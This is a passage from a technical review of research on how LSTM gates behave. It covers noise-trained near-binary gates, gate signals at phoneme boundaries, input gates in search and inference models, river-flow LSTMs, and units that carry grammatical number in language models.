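Here a is the usual weighted sum, U is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each gate at each step, and τ is the temperature, a constant they set to 0.9.

With a = 0, the gate would be at 0.5 without noise. A draw of U = 0.1 moves it to 0.08, and a draw of U = 0.9 moves it to 0.92. With a = 5, the gate would be at 0.993, and the same two draws give 0.96 and 0.9997. The noise therefore makes a gate almost random when its weighted sum is near 0 and hardly affects it when the sum is far from 0. Training raises the sum where the network predicts better with the gate open and lowers it where the network predicts better with the gate closed.

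As the temperature approaches zero, the formula's random draws approach either 0 or 1. At a temperature of 0.9, with a = 0, about three-quarters of the draws still fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Li and colleagues report that the temperature made no significant difference. According to the notes to their code, *g2 lstm*, each gate received the noise with a probability of only 0.2 in all the paper's experiments.

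The method was tested on translation between German and English in both directions, and on predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model just as uncertain. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and human ones.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary LSTM | Steeper sigmoid | Noise on the gates |
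|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, Penn Treebank | perplexity, lower is better | 57.3 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| German to English | BLEU, higher is better | 31.00 | 29.73 | 31.95 |
| English to German | BLEU, higher is better | 21.89 | 21.64 | 22.43 |

Pushing these gates towards 0 and 1 did not hurt performance, so the networks did not need the middle values. It is less clear that near-binary gates are better, because the gains are small and Li and colleagues give one score per model, without the spread over repeated training runs. The gains may also come from the noise added during training, which can reduce overfitting by itself. Li and colleagues did not test noise that leaves the gates in the middle.

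*Bivariate Beta-LSTM* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2019) later compared the method with an ordinary LSTM on other tasks. On six sentence-classification datasets, the accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, less than the spread between runs. The method lowered the error from 5.1% to 3.5% on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, but it did not improve image captioning. Song and colleagues were proposing a rival design, so they may not have tuned this one as carefully as their own.

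Li and colleagues also tried pushing the output gates towards 0 and 1 along with the input and forget gates. Performance dropped, though they don't report by how much. They attribute the drop to output gates usually needing finer gradations. If so, the output gate adjusts how much signal passes instead of switching it on or off, which counts against the first claim for that gate.

In the noise-trained translation model, the forget gates clustered near 0 and near 1, while the input gates clustered only near 1. The input gates are saturated, which satisfies the first claim, but they do little to support the third, because a gate that is open at nearly every word does not select what matters.

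The forget gates fit the standard account better. In a few sample sentences, Li and colleagues averaged the first-layer gate values at each word. Low forget-gate averages occurred mostly at function words such as conjunctions, at punctuation marks, and at clause boundaries. This matches the second claim, that the forget gate erases outdated content. Researchers have also found gate activity at linguistic boundaries in other models.

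Li and colleagues also rounded the weights of the input and forget gates to five values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. The German-to-English score of the noise-trained model fell slightly, from 31.95 to 31.44, but that of the ordinary model fell from 31.00 to 21.97. This larger drop suggests that the rest of the ordinary network relied on precise middle values in its gates, since disturbing meaningless values should have done little damage.

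### Layer, task and training

Li and colleagues' histograms come from a first layer, which is also where Karpathy and colleagues found diffuse gates, so the two studies agree about the one layer they both describe. They would conflict only if the second layer of the translation model were also diffuse, and Li and colleagues do not show that layer.

A third LSTM gave similar results. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) trained a two-layer LSTM to recognize how a radio signal was modulated, and drew saturation plots with the same thresholds. In the first layer, all three kinds of gate lay close to the origin and no forget gate was right-saturated. The plots are weak evidence because they cover a single signal of 128 samples, but they come from data very unlike novels or translated sentences.

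Later language models with other designs show a similar difference between layers. In *GatedFWA* (2025), an attention-based model with a memory gate that works like a forget gate, the gate values are widely spread in the lower layers and peaked near 1 in deeper ones. The paper's interpretation is that early layers filter local detail and later layers retain information. *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (2023) reports a median forget gate of 0.98 in the top layer. Built-in lower bounds raise the gates in that model's higher layers, so the figure partly reflects the design.

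The layer can't be the whole explanation, however. When Li and colleagues added noise during training, keeping the task and architecture the same, the forget gates of a first layer moved to both ends of the range and the translations got slightly better. First-layer gates can therefore be nearly binary, depending on how the network is trained.

Regularization could also affect how often gates are fully open or closed. Penalties on large weights keep gates away from 0 and 1, as they did in the counting experiments. Both studies used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and chose its strength by performance on held-out data. Neither compares the gates of networks trained with and without dropout, so its effect on these results is unknown. The training signal can also change how gates behave. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019)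 applied Karpathy and colleagues' thresholds to GRUs and found clear differences between ordinary networks and networks given extra training on where to direct their attention.

Middle values may also be left over from the start of training. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that gates with a bias of zero start near 0.5, and that saturated gates learn slowly because their gradients are weak. They compared forget gates before and after training on the task of reproducing ten digits after a gap of hundreds of steps. In a standard LSTM, the gates never rose high enough and the network made no progress. When the gates started evenly spread between 0 and 1, the network made some progress, but their distribution hardly changed.

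These histograms use each unit's average over time, so a gate that switched between 0 and 1 could appear at 0.5. They still show that a trained network's gates can stay close to their initial values. Li and colleagues give no histogram from before training, so it is unclear how much training contributed to the mid-range gate values they report.

The task could also account for some of the difference. A character-level model has to retain information about a quotation mark for dozens or hundreds of steps, while Li and colleagues left out sentences of more than 64 words or word pieces. Over shorter gaps, a forget gate can take lower values and still preserve enough information.

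The evidence that the task matters is more direct for input gates. Song and colleagues plotted histograms of input gate values in networks that classified customer reviews as positive or negative. In every model they compared, more values were near 0 than near 1, which they attribute to only a few words determining a review's sentiment. In the noise-trained translation model, the input gates were near 1. Translation requires most of the words in a sentence, so both results fit the third claim, although the networks also differed in size and training.

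In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017), several units in a small GRU trained on arithmetic expressions ignored their previous state much of the time. Karpathy and colleagues found no LSTM unit that did so consistently, but the two studies differ in both architecture and task.

For forget gates, layer is the best supported of these explanations, because the same pattern appears in three LSTMs with different tasks. None of the studies varied layer, task and regularization one at a time, which would be necessary to separate their effects.

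### What a half-open input gate lets through

An input gate of 0.5 does not discard half of the information in a word, though Li and colleagues treat a middle value as a failure to decide whether to take information in. Suppose a unit starts with an empty cell state and has to distinguish *wrong* from *right*, with a positive candidate for one and an equally large negative candidate for the other. The table gives three hypothetical solutions, all with the output gate at 1.

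| Input gate | Candidate | Cell state | Hidden state | Weight in next layer | Signal received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ±0.45 | ±0.45 | ±0.42 | 1.0 | ±0.42 |
| 0.5 | ±0.90 | ±0.45 | ±0.42 | 1.0 | ±0.42 |
| 0.5 | ±0.45 | ±0.225 | ±0.22 | 1.9 | ±0.42 |

In the second row, a larger candidate makes up for the half-open gate, as it could in a counting unit. In the third, the cell state is half as large, and a larger weight in the next layer makes up for it. The next layer receives the same signal in all three cases, so it can distinguish the two words equally well.

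This compensation has limits. The candidate cannot exceed 1, so a unit with its input gate at 0.5 can add at most 0.5 in one step. A larger weight in the next layer also enlarges everything else in the cell state. If the candidates are equally large but the gate is at 0.5 for *wrong* and at 1 for the other words, *wrong* counts half as much as each of the others, whatever the weight. Any noise in the hidden state also makes a small difference harder to detect than a large one.

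Middle values matter more in a forget gate because its losses compound. At a constant 0.5, about a thousandth of the content remains after ten steps. A weight of 1,000 would restore the content's original size, but it would also multiply whatever the unit had added since. Unless the network keeps renewing the content, a forget gate at 0.5 limits how long a unit can remember. Li and colleagues' histogram of forget gates is therefore stronger evidence against the standard account than their histogram of input gates.

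An open input gate can be equally misleading. *Learning Recurrent Binary/Ternary Weights* (2018) examined a character-level LSTM whose weights could take only two values. Its input and output gates tended to let everything through, but its candidate tended to block all information, leaving little for the input gate to admit. Someone who looked only at the input gate would wrongly conclude that the network was taking in every character.

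A gate's average value doesn't show how often it is fully open or closed. An average of 0.50 could come from gates that are all half-open or from an equal mix of open and closed gates. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) reports such an average for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that is not an LSTM. Its input gate settled at an average of about 0.50 during training, while the lowest and highest values were near 0 and 1.

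Li and colleagues use such an average to interpret how the ordinary LSTM handles one word. In a sample sentence, its first-layer input gates averaged less than 0.5 at *wrong*. From this, Li and colleagues conclude that meaningful words like *wrong* "are not included into LSTM", so the network cannot encode them effectively and translates badly.

The average doesn't support that conclusion. If 100 of the 256 input gates were fully open and the rest were at 0.1, the average would be 0.45. Those 100 units would be more than enough to record a word, since 15 units with two distinguishable values each could represent all 25,000 entries in the model's vocabulary. Even if every gate were at 0.45, the candidate values they multiply could be large.

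A closed input gate at the English word *wrong* also could not explain a failure to translate the German word into *wrong*, because a standard decoder reads an English word only after producing it. The closed gate might harm the words that follow.

Li and colleagues could have tested this directly by trying to recover the word from the cell state, or by forcing the input gates open at *wrong* to see whether the translation improved. They report neither test. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) treats a similar measurement more carefully. In an LSTM that learned its task, the average forget gate value rose at uninformative symbols, as the standard account predicts. The paper notes that this average does not determine whether the network preserves its state, because the input gate, candidate and output gate also matter. It therefore also measures how much the hidden state changed at each symbol. These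 changes became smaller at uninformative symbols than at informative ones.

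## Gate activity at phoneme boundaries and key words

In Li and colleagues' translation model, the forget gates were often low at clause boundaries, but the evidence was a few sample sentences. Speech recordings allow a larger test, because annotators have marked where each phoneme (a single speech sound, such as the *s* in *sun*) begins. If the forget gate erases outdated content, its value should fall when one phoneme ends and the next begins. *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Chung and Lee, 2017) compared such marks with the gate values of LSTMs and GRUs.

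### From gate values to boundaries

The experiment used TIMIT, a collection of spoken English sentences, with 4,620 recordings for training and 1,680 for testing. The network received each recording as a series of short frames, each described by 39 numbers. It was trained, without phoneme labels, to reproduce every frame after passing it through a recurrent layer of 32 units.

For each kind of gate, Wang and colleagues averaged the gate's value over all 32 units at each frame and subtracted each average from the next. They placed a boundary wherever this difference exceeded a threshold and was larger than the differences just before and after it. For example, averages of 0.50, 0.51, 0.53, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.67 give differences of 0.01, 0.02, 0.13, 0.02 and −0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the only boundary is at the jump from 0.53 to 0.66. An equally sharp fall would not be marked as a boundary.

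A predicted boundary counts as correct if it lies within 20 milliseconds of a marked one. Predicting a boundary every 40 milliseconds therefore finds almost all the marked ones, although only 55% of the predictions are correct. To penalize surplus boundaries, the researchers used the R-value, which is 100 for a perfect result and only 31 for a boundary every 40 milliseconds.

| Signal used to place boundaries | R-value |
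|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.5 |
| Clustering of similar frames | 81.6 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.2 |
| GRU reset gate | 78.9 |
| Errors of a network that predicts the next frame | 76.0 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.8 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.2 |
| LSTM output gate | 62.0 |

The forget gate follows phoneme boundaries far better than evenly spaced guesses do, while the output gate does no better than the guesses. In an example recording, the GRU gates moved roughly like the LSTM's forget gate and opposite to its input gate, so the input gate probably falls where the forget gate rises. Wang and colleagues do not mention reversing their rule for the input gate, so its score may be too low.

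Clustering, a conventional method that groups similar-sounding frames, scored higher than any LSTM gate. Phoneme boundaries are thus largely detectable from changes in the sound, and a gate could follow them because its input changes there. But the gates contained information that the prediction errors lacked. Combining the errors of a four-layer predictor with its own gate signal raised the R-value from 76.1 to 83.2, and from 73.7 to 81.5 on recordings with added noise.

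Wang and colleagues report the best result over several thresholds and don't give the spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### A rising forget gate keeps more

The forget gate scores well under a rule that detects rises in its activity, but when the gate rises, the cell keeps a larger share of its old state. According to the second claim of the standard account, the forget gate should fall at a boundary.

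The GRU's update gate works in the opposite direction to the LSTM's forget gate, since a GRU unit keeps its old value when the update gate is near 0. Wang and colleagues call the two gates similar because both control overwriting, but a rise in the update gate means more overwriting and a rise in the forget gate means less. The GRU result therefore fits the idea that the network clears its memory at a boundary, while the LSTM result, taken at face value, contradicts it.

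The two results could still agree if the forget gate dips briefly at each boundary and then recovers. Because the recovery is a rise, the rule would count it as correct if it came within 20 milliseconds of the boundary. The R-value cannot distinguish this pattern from a rise to a peak.

In an earlier experiment, Wu and King (2016, *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*) trained an LSTM with 256 units to turn a description of a text into the acoustic features of speech. The average forget gate activation peaked at phoneme boundaries and declined within each phoneme. On average, then, this layer kept the most old content at the moments when, according to the standard account, it should erase it. Keeping old content at a boundary might help a speech synthesizer move smoothly from one sound to the next, but Wu and King did not test this.

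Wu and King also call the match with the phoneme boundaries unsurprising, because the network's input already contained them. At each step, the input included the current phoneme, its neighbours, and the position of the frame within the phoneme. They could have tested whether the gates depended on this information by training a second network without the position features.

### Opposite changes within one average

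Even if we know whether the average gate value rises or falls, we can't tell what individual units do. The table gives hypothetical forget gate values for a layer of four units before a boundary and three possible sets of values after it.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boundary | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After: all gates rise a little | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
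| After: unit 1 erases, the rest keep more | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| After: unit 1 erases, the average stays put | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the second and third cases, unit 1 clears its content at the boundary, as the standard account predicts, but the average rises or stays the same. A unit that stores the current phoneme could clear at the boundary while other units track features that change more slowly, such as the speaker's pitch.

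Wang and colleagues partly address this by plotting eight individual units for an example recording. They describe the changes as fairly consistent across units, which suggests that the average is not just what is left after large opposite changes cancel out. But eight units in one recording cannot rule out that a few other units erase their contents.

A low forget gate also erases nothing if the cell state is already near zero, and the network in this experiment had little need to store anything. It had to reproduce each frame as it received it, which it could in principle have done without memory. Earlier frames may have helped somewhat, because a layer of 32 units had to pass on 39 numbers. But the task did not require keeping any phoneme in memory until the next one began, so it is unclear what stored content would have become outdated at a boundary.

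Wang and colleagues do not report a score for an untrained LSTM, which is needed as a control. Every gate depends on the current input, so even with random weights its value will usually change when the sound changes. If an untrained LSTM also scored close to 79, its gates would follow boundaries without any training.

### Input gates in a search engine

If the third claim is right, input gate values in text should be higher at words that matter for the task. Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2015) looked at this in a web search network in *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. The network turned a query and a document title into one list of numbers each, and training on 200,000 pairs of queries and clicked titles made the two lists similar when the title was a good match.

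The researchers removed the forget gate from this LSTM because the length of every query or title is known in advance and each one starts from an empty cell state. The network therefore provides no evidence on the second claim, but it is a fairly clean test of the third, since whatever the input gate lets in stays in the sum.

Palangi and colleagues' main example pairs the query *hotels in shanghai* with the title *shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai discount and reservation*. In a plot of the input gates, most of the 32 units had very small values at *accommodation*, *discount* and *reservation*. They conclude that the input gates reduce the effect of unimportant words, so that these words do not spoil the match with the query.

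Their own method for finding key words gives a different result for one of the three, *discount*. It counts how many of the ten units most active at the end of the title change markedly at each word. A key word is one where more than four change, both in a network that reads the title forwards and in another that reads it backwards. *Discount* is the only word that passes, with counts of five and seven. *Hotel* fails because its counts are eight and four.

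The counts do not strictly contradict the gate plot, because they come from a bidirectional model that may not be the one plotted. They also measure changes in the hidden state, which depends on the candidate, the output gate and the old cell state as well as the input gate. The unit's output can therefore change a lot even when the input gate's value is small.

A comparison with an ordinary recurrent network is also mixed. At the word *in*, six of the ordinary network's ten most active units changed, compared with one in the LSTM, which fits the idea that the LSTM suppresses unimportant words. But at *discount*, three changed in the ordinary network and five in the LSTM.

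The third claim also needs a measure of importance that does not come from the network. *Accommodation* is nearly a synonym of *hotels*, so it arguably matters to this query. Phoneme boundaries come from annotators, but here the researchers decided which words were important after seeing the plot. In a proper control, people would rate the words of many titles in advance, and researchers would then compare the input gates at high-rated and low-rated words of similar frequency. To show that a low gate protects the match, researchers would also have to force it open and see whether the match gets worse. Researchers have run causal tests of this general kind on single units that carry grammatical number.

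### Three gates and a shared slope

In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) examined both how open the gates were and how much they mattered to the network's decision. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their network read each sentence separately with one LSTM, compared the two sentences word by word, and passed the result to a second LSTM.

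At each word, they computed the saliency of every gate value, which is the slope of the decision's score with respect to that value. A large slope means that a small change in the gate would noticeably change the score. They combined the slopes of all units into one number per kind of gate, and did the same for the gate values.

The first sentence was always *A kid is playing in the garden*. When the second was *A kid is having fun in the garden with her family*, the network correctly classified it as neither following from the first nor contradicting it. The slopes were largest and the gate values were high at *with her family*, which the first sentence does not mention. When the second sentence was *A kid is taking a nap in the garden*, the slopes in the second LSTM were largest at *nap*.

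The slopes tended to peak at the same words for all three kinds of gate. This might suggest that the gates do not have separate jobs, but the LSTM equations produce some of the agreement. If s is the slope of the score with respect to a unit's cell state at a given word, then

```
slope for the input gate  = s × g
slope for the forget gate = s × cₜ₋₁
```

The slopes for the input and forget gates both contain s, the slope of the score with respect to the cell state, so both tend to be large at words where the decision depends strongly on the cell state. The output gate's slope is also linked to s, because the cell state affects the score partly through the hidden state. A high slope doesn't mean that a gate is open, since a nearly closed input gate has a high slope if the candidate it multiplies is large and the decision depends on that unit.

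In the first LSTM, the high gate values at *with her family* are weak evidence for the third claim. This LSTM reads each sentence separately, so its gate values would be the same if the first sentence had mentioned the family, and they cannot reflect whether the phrase is new. The second LSTM receives the comparison, so its gates could reflect this. A useful control would add the family to the first sentence, keep the second fixed, and check whether the second LSTM's gates close at the phrase. Ghaeini and colleagues show plots for three sentence pairs, but include no such control and no statistics over the test set.

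### Snow and soil water in river models

A river basin stores water much as a cell state stores a value, so the two can be compared. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with ten units to predict a river's daily flow from the previous 365 days of weather. One network was for a basin with heavy snow and another for a basin without snow. Neither received data on snow cover or soil water.

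In the snowy basin, the cell states of some units correlated strongly with the amount of water stored as snow. During one winter, the cell state of one such unit began to grow in October, when temperatures dropped to freezing, and shrank when temperatures rose again. Precipitation increased it and sunshine decreased it, but only at temperatures around or below freezing, as one would expect of stored snow.

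This is evidence about the cell state, not the gates. Like Karpathy and colleagues' line-length unit, the cell state could shrink through a lower forget gate or through negative additions, and Kratzert and colleagues do not report the gate values.

The correlations also lack a baseline. Snow follows the seasons, so a unit that simply tracks temperature, one of the inputs, could also correlate with snow. The snow and soil values came from another hydrological model instead of measurements. The units matched groundwater storage better in the basin where groundwater contributed less to the river, and this result remained unexplained.

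Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained one LSTM on 669 British river basins and then fitted a linear formula that estimates soil moisture or snow depth from all its cell states together. The estimates explained over 80% of the variation in the target values, which again came largely from a model. As added controls, the researchers swapped the targets between basins or shifted them in time, and found that the information in the cell states was specific to the place and date. A shared seasonal cycle therefore cannot account for the whole result. The formula shows that the cell states contain this information, but not whether the network uses it to predict river flow or which gates put it there.

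*CustomLSTM*, a tutorial for the NeuralHydrology software package (which shares its name with the 2019 paper), plots every gate of a 20-unit LSTM over one year in one basin. It notes activity around days 25 and 220, which coincides with heavy rain. Rain is an input to the gates, so some response is expected even if the units store or erase nothing. Comparing days with equal rainfall but different amounts of snow on the ground would show whether the gates also depend on the water already stored in the basin.

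## Units that carry grammatical number

Averages over a whole layer can hide a few units that work exactly as the standard account describes. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, searched for such units in a trained language model. They switched off one unit at a time, found two that the model needed to match a verb to a distant subject, and plotted their gate values at each word. These two units are the closest described so far to Olah's tutorial example, in which a cell state holds the subject's gender.

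### The agreement test

The model came from Gulordava and colleagues, who had trained it to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, with no extra training on grammar. It has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

In *the boys near the car greet the guy*, the verb must agree with *boys*, although the closest noun before it is *car*. The test gives the model the sentence up to the verb and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to *greet* than to *greets*, so guessing would score 50%. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) introduced this kind of test for LSTMs because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb.

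Lakretz and colleagues built seven types of sentence, from *the boy greets the guy* to *the boy near the car kindly greets the guy*. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. A noun between the subject and the verb is a distractor when its number differs from the subject's.

### Switching off one unit at a time

The researchers switched off each of the 1,300 units in turn, fixing its activation at zero and rerunning the tests. They did not retrain the network, so it could not learn to compensate for the missing unit, as a network trained without it can.

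Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when a distractor stood between the subject and the verb. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Between subject and verb | Singular subject, intact | Without unit 988 | Plural subject, intact | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
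| nothing | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| *probably* | 100 | – | 99.6 | – |
| *most probably* | 99.9 | – | 99.3 | – |
| *openly and deliberately* | 98.7 | 82.0 | 99.3 | 79.2 |
| *near Pat* | 99.3 | – | 68.9 | 39.9 |
| *near the car(s)*, same number as subject | 99.2 | – | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| *near the car(s)*, other number | 87.2 | 54.2 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| *near the car(s) kindly*, same number | 99.5 | – | 99.8 | – |
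| *near the car(s) kindly*, other number | 91.2 | 54.0 | 99.2 | 63.7 |

Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowered it only on those with singular subjects. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Accuracy also drops by 17 to 20 points when *openly and deliberately*, which contains no noun, separates the subject from the verb, so distance matters as well as distractors. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit had no similar effect.

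### The gates of the two units

Lakretz and colleagues set out an ideal pattern for a unit that has to carry a singular subject past a distractor:

1. At the subject, the forget gate drops to 0 and clears the old content, and the input gate opens to let in the candidate.
2. From the next word until the verb, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit's hidden state shows the number.

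They then plotted the average candidate, input gate, forget gate and cell state at each word of sentences like *the boy near the cars greets the guy*. Both units followed the first two steps, except that at the word after the subject, the input gate was lower than at the subject but not yet at zero.

Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number. The cell equation suggests that the delay also lets the singular unit build up its content gradually. Just before the verb, the unit's cell state is below −1, but a single step can add only i × g, whose size is always less than 1. The content must therefore have built up over more than one step, which the half-closed gate after the subject would allow.

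The second claim of the standard account holds for these two units, because the forget gate falls when a new subject arrives and stays high while the old number still matters. The third claim also fits, because the input gate is open at the subject and closed at the distractor.

The fifth claim, that gates only regulate while the candidate supplies the content, fits less well. The singular unit's input gate opens for singular subjects and not for plural ones, so the gate's value itself distinguishes the two. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had found number information in the gates of the same network. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verb's number from one kind of value at a time. For sentences the network got right, accuracy was 91% from the second layer's cell states and 86 or 87% from each of its three kinds of gate.

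### A unit that tracks the sentence

The number units need information about whether the subject's verb is still to come in order for their gates to open and close at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues looked for other units that could supply it. They fitted a linear formula that uses the hidden state of every unit to estimate how many phrases are still open at each word. The formula explained 85% of the variation in this number in new sentences, and a small group of units had unusually large weights.

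In one of these, unit 1150, the cell state rose after the subject, stayed positive until the verb, and dropped sharply afterwards. It did so even when two other nouns and verbs came between the subject and its verb.

Unit 1150's connections to the number units are among the strongest in the network. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming weights, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, which prepares the number units for a new subject.

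The weights show a plausible way for unit 1150 to control the number units' gates, but they do not measure its effect. Lakretz and colleagues switched off the syntax units as a group. In four of five tests with an intervening noun, this lowered accuracy more than switching off random groups of the same size, and the fifth result was borderline. A more direct test would switch off unit 1150 alone and check whether the number units' gates still open and close at the right words.

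### Number over short distances

The network got almost every short sentence right without either number unit, so it must also store number elsewhere. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from all the other cell states as the network read the subject. They then applied it to the cell states at later words in sentences with a distractor.

The classifier worked fairly well up to the article before the distractor. At the distractor itself, its score fell to zero. It got the number wrong every time because the cell states had switched to the number of the latest noun.

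Ten units in the second layer behaved in this way and also had outgoing weights that separated singular from plural verbs. Switching off all ten damaged agreement in the easy sentences significantly more than switching off ten random units did. These short-range units replace the stored number at every noun, whether or not it is a subject. Their combined effect may outweigh that of the long-range units, which almost always held the right number even when the network got the verb wrong.

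### A second method on the same network

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) examined the same network and sentences without switching units off. They measured how much the subject's number affects the score of the correct verb relative to the wrong one. They then used the chain rule of calculus to split this influence into a separate amount for each path through the gates, candidates and cell states.

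In every sentence type, the path with the largest share of positive influence ran through the candidates of both layers and then along the second layer's cell state to the verb. When a phrase like *near the car* followed the subject, this path carried 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. Both shares are large for one path among almost 7,000, but other paths carried at least 90% of the positive influence.

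The same two units had the most influence within this path. But Lu and colleagues found that both units mattered for singular and plural subjects, including when the verb directly followed the subject. They suggest that zero is the wrong neutral value for ablation. If a unit is strongly negative for singular subjects and near zero for plural ones, setting it to zero would barely change it when the subject is plural, even though its value still helps distinguish plural from singular.

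Lu and colleagues also fixed parts of the network at their average values over all sentences. For sentences with *near the car(s)*, they report these accuracies:

| What varies with the sentence | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 87% |
| Everything except the candidates at the subject | 51% |
| Only the candidates at the subject | 70% |
| Everything except the candidates at the intervening noun | 93% |

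With every gate fixed at its average, the candidates at the subject still carried enough information to keep accuracy well above chance. If Lu and colleagues averaged separately for each position in the sentence, as their notation suggests, the fixed input gates would still open at the subject and close at the distractor. The result therefore shows that much of the number information reaches the cell state through the candidate, as the fifth claim says, but it doesn't show that the network can do without this gate pattern.

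The last row is evidence against the third claim for the layer as a whole. Fixing the candidates at a distractor raised accuracy from 74% to 94% after singular subjects and from 80% to 92% after plural ones, so the distractor's number normally gets in and lowers accuracy. Some of it gets in through the two number units. The distractor's influence through either unit was smaller than the subject's, but it was more harmful than its influence through a randomly chosen unit in 78 to 94% of comparisons. The units' input gates evidently do not close completely, and their strong connections to the verbs amplify what gets through.

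Other errors begin before any distractor appears. Giulianelli and colleagues found that in sentences where the network predicted the wrong verb, their classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it. They then shifted the hidden and cell states at the subject towards the correct number and let the network process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on a set of natural sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. This confirms that what the network stores at the subject affects its verb prediction several words later, but it isn't a way to improve the model because the shift uses the right answer.

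### Italian and twenty training runs

A mechanism found in one network could be an accident of its random starting weights. Lakretz and colleagues state in a footnote that their key findings also appeared in English networks with other starting weights and settings. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports a detailed replication in an Italian network of the same size, trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia, and in 19 more that differed only in their starting weights.

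In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English units. Its input gate rose at the subject, then fell to zero and stayed there until the verb, while its forget gate stayed high. In seven of these networks, a single unit stored both singular and plural, with its cell state positive for one and negative for the other.

The Italian networks depended less on any single unit. In the published network, switching off the most important unit, number 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular distractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural one. Switching off a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the networks. When the researchers switched off several units together, accuracy for plural subjects with a singular distractor fell to chance after two units on average, and after fewer than four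 in every network. With more units off, it fell to around 10% because the networks defaulted to the singular.

Italian adjectives also agree with their subject in gender, which allows a test close to Olah's example. In *il bambino accanto alla madre è bello* ("the boy near the mother is pretty"), the adjective must be masculine despite the feminine noun in between. Switching off three units brought gender agreement close to chance. In the published network, from the subject to the adjective, the cell state of the most important gender unit stayed positive if the subject was feminine and negative if it was masculine. This supports Olah's description of what a cell state might hold, although the plots for this unit do not show its gates.

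### The output gate and nested sentences

Under the fourth claim, the output gate should hide the number until just before the verb. The 2019 plots leave out the output gate, so they don't directly test this claim for the English units. The follow-up, however, plots the hidden state of Italian unit 815, which would stay near zero if the output gate were closed. This hidden state differed between singular and plural subjects from the subject to the verb, so the fourth claim fails for this unit.

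Giulianelli and colleagues' classifiers also predicted grammatical number from the hidden states of the English network's whole second layer with 90% accuracy, almost as well as from its cell states. The two English number units also seem to suppress each other while one of them holds a number. They can do this only through their hidden states, so their output gates must be at least partly open.

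Showing the number early does little harm when only one verb is still to come, but it can do harm when there are two, as in *the boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers*. The network has to hold the plural of *boys* until *know* and, meanwhile, the singular of *father* until *watches*.

Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the network would fail at the inner verb in such sentences, because the few long-range units would already be storing the outer subject's number and the short-range units would switch at the noun after the inner subject. They tested this on 4,096 Italian sentences of each type.

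The network performed almost perfectly when the second subject came after the first verb, as in *the son says that the friend near the boy knows*. In nested sentences, it did better than chance on the outer verb. When the two subjects differed in number and another noun separated the inner subject from its verb, the network more often than not wrongly gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject.

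The hidden state of unit 815 may explain why the network's errors on the inner verb followed the outer subject, because it still showed that subject's number when the network had to choose the inner verb. If the unit's output gate had stayed closed until the outer verb, this number would not have affected the inner verb. The short-range units would have carried only the latest noun's number, so the network might still have failed, but its errors would not have followed the outer subject. Closing the gate artificially at the inner verb would test this, but the follow-up does not report such an experiment.

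When no extra noun came between the inner subject and its verb, the network still made many errors but did better than chance, presumably because the short-range units could help. The researchers also asked 61 Italian-speaking students to spot agreement errors in similar sentences. The students also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they scored slightly above chance on the hardest sentences.

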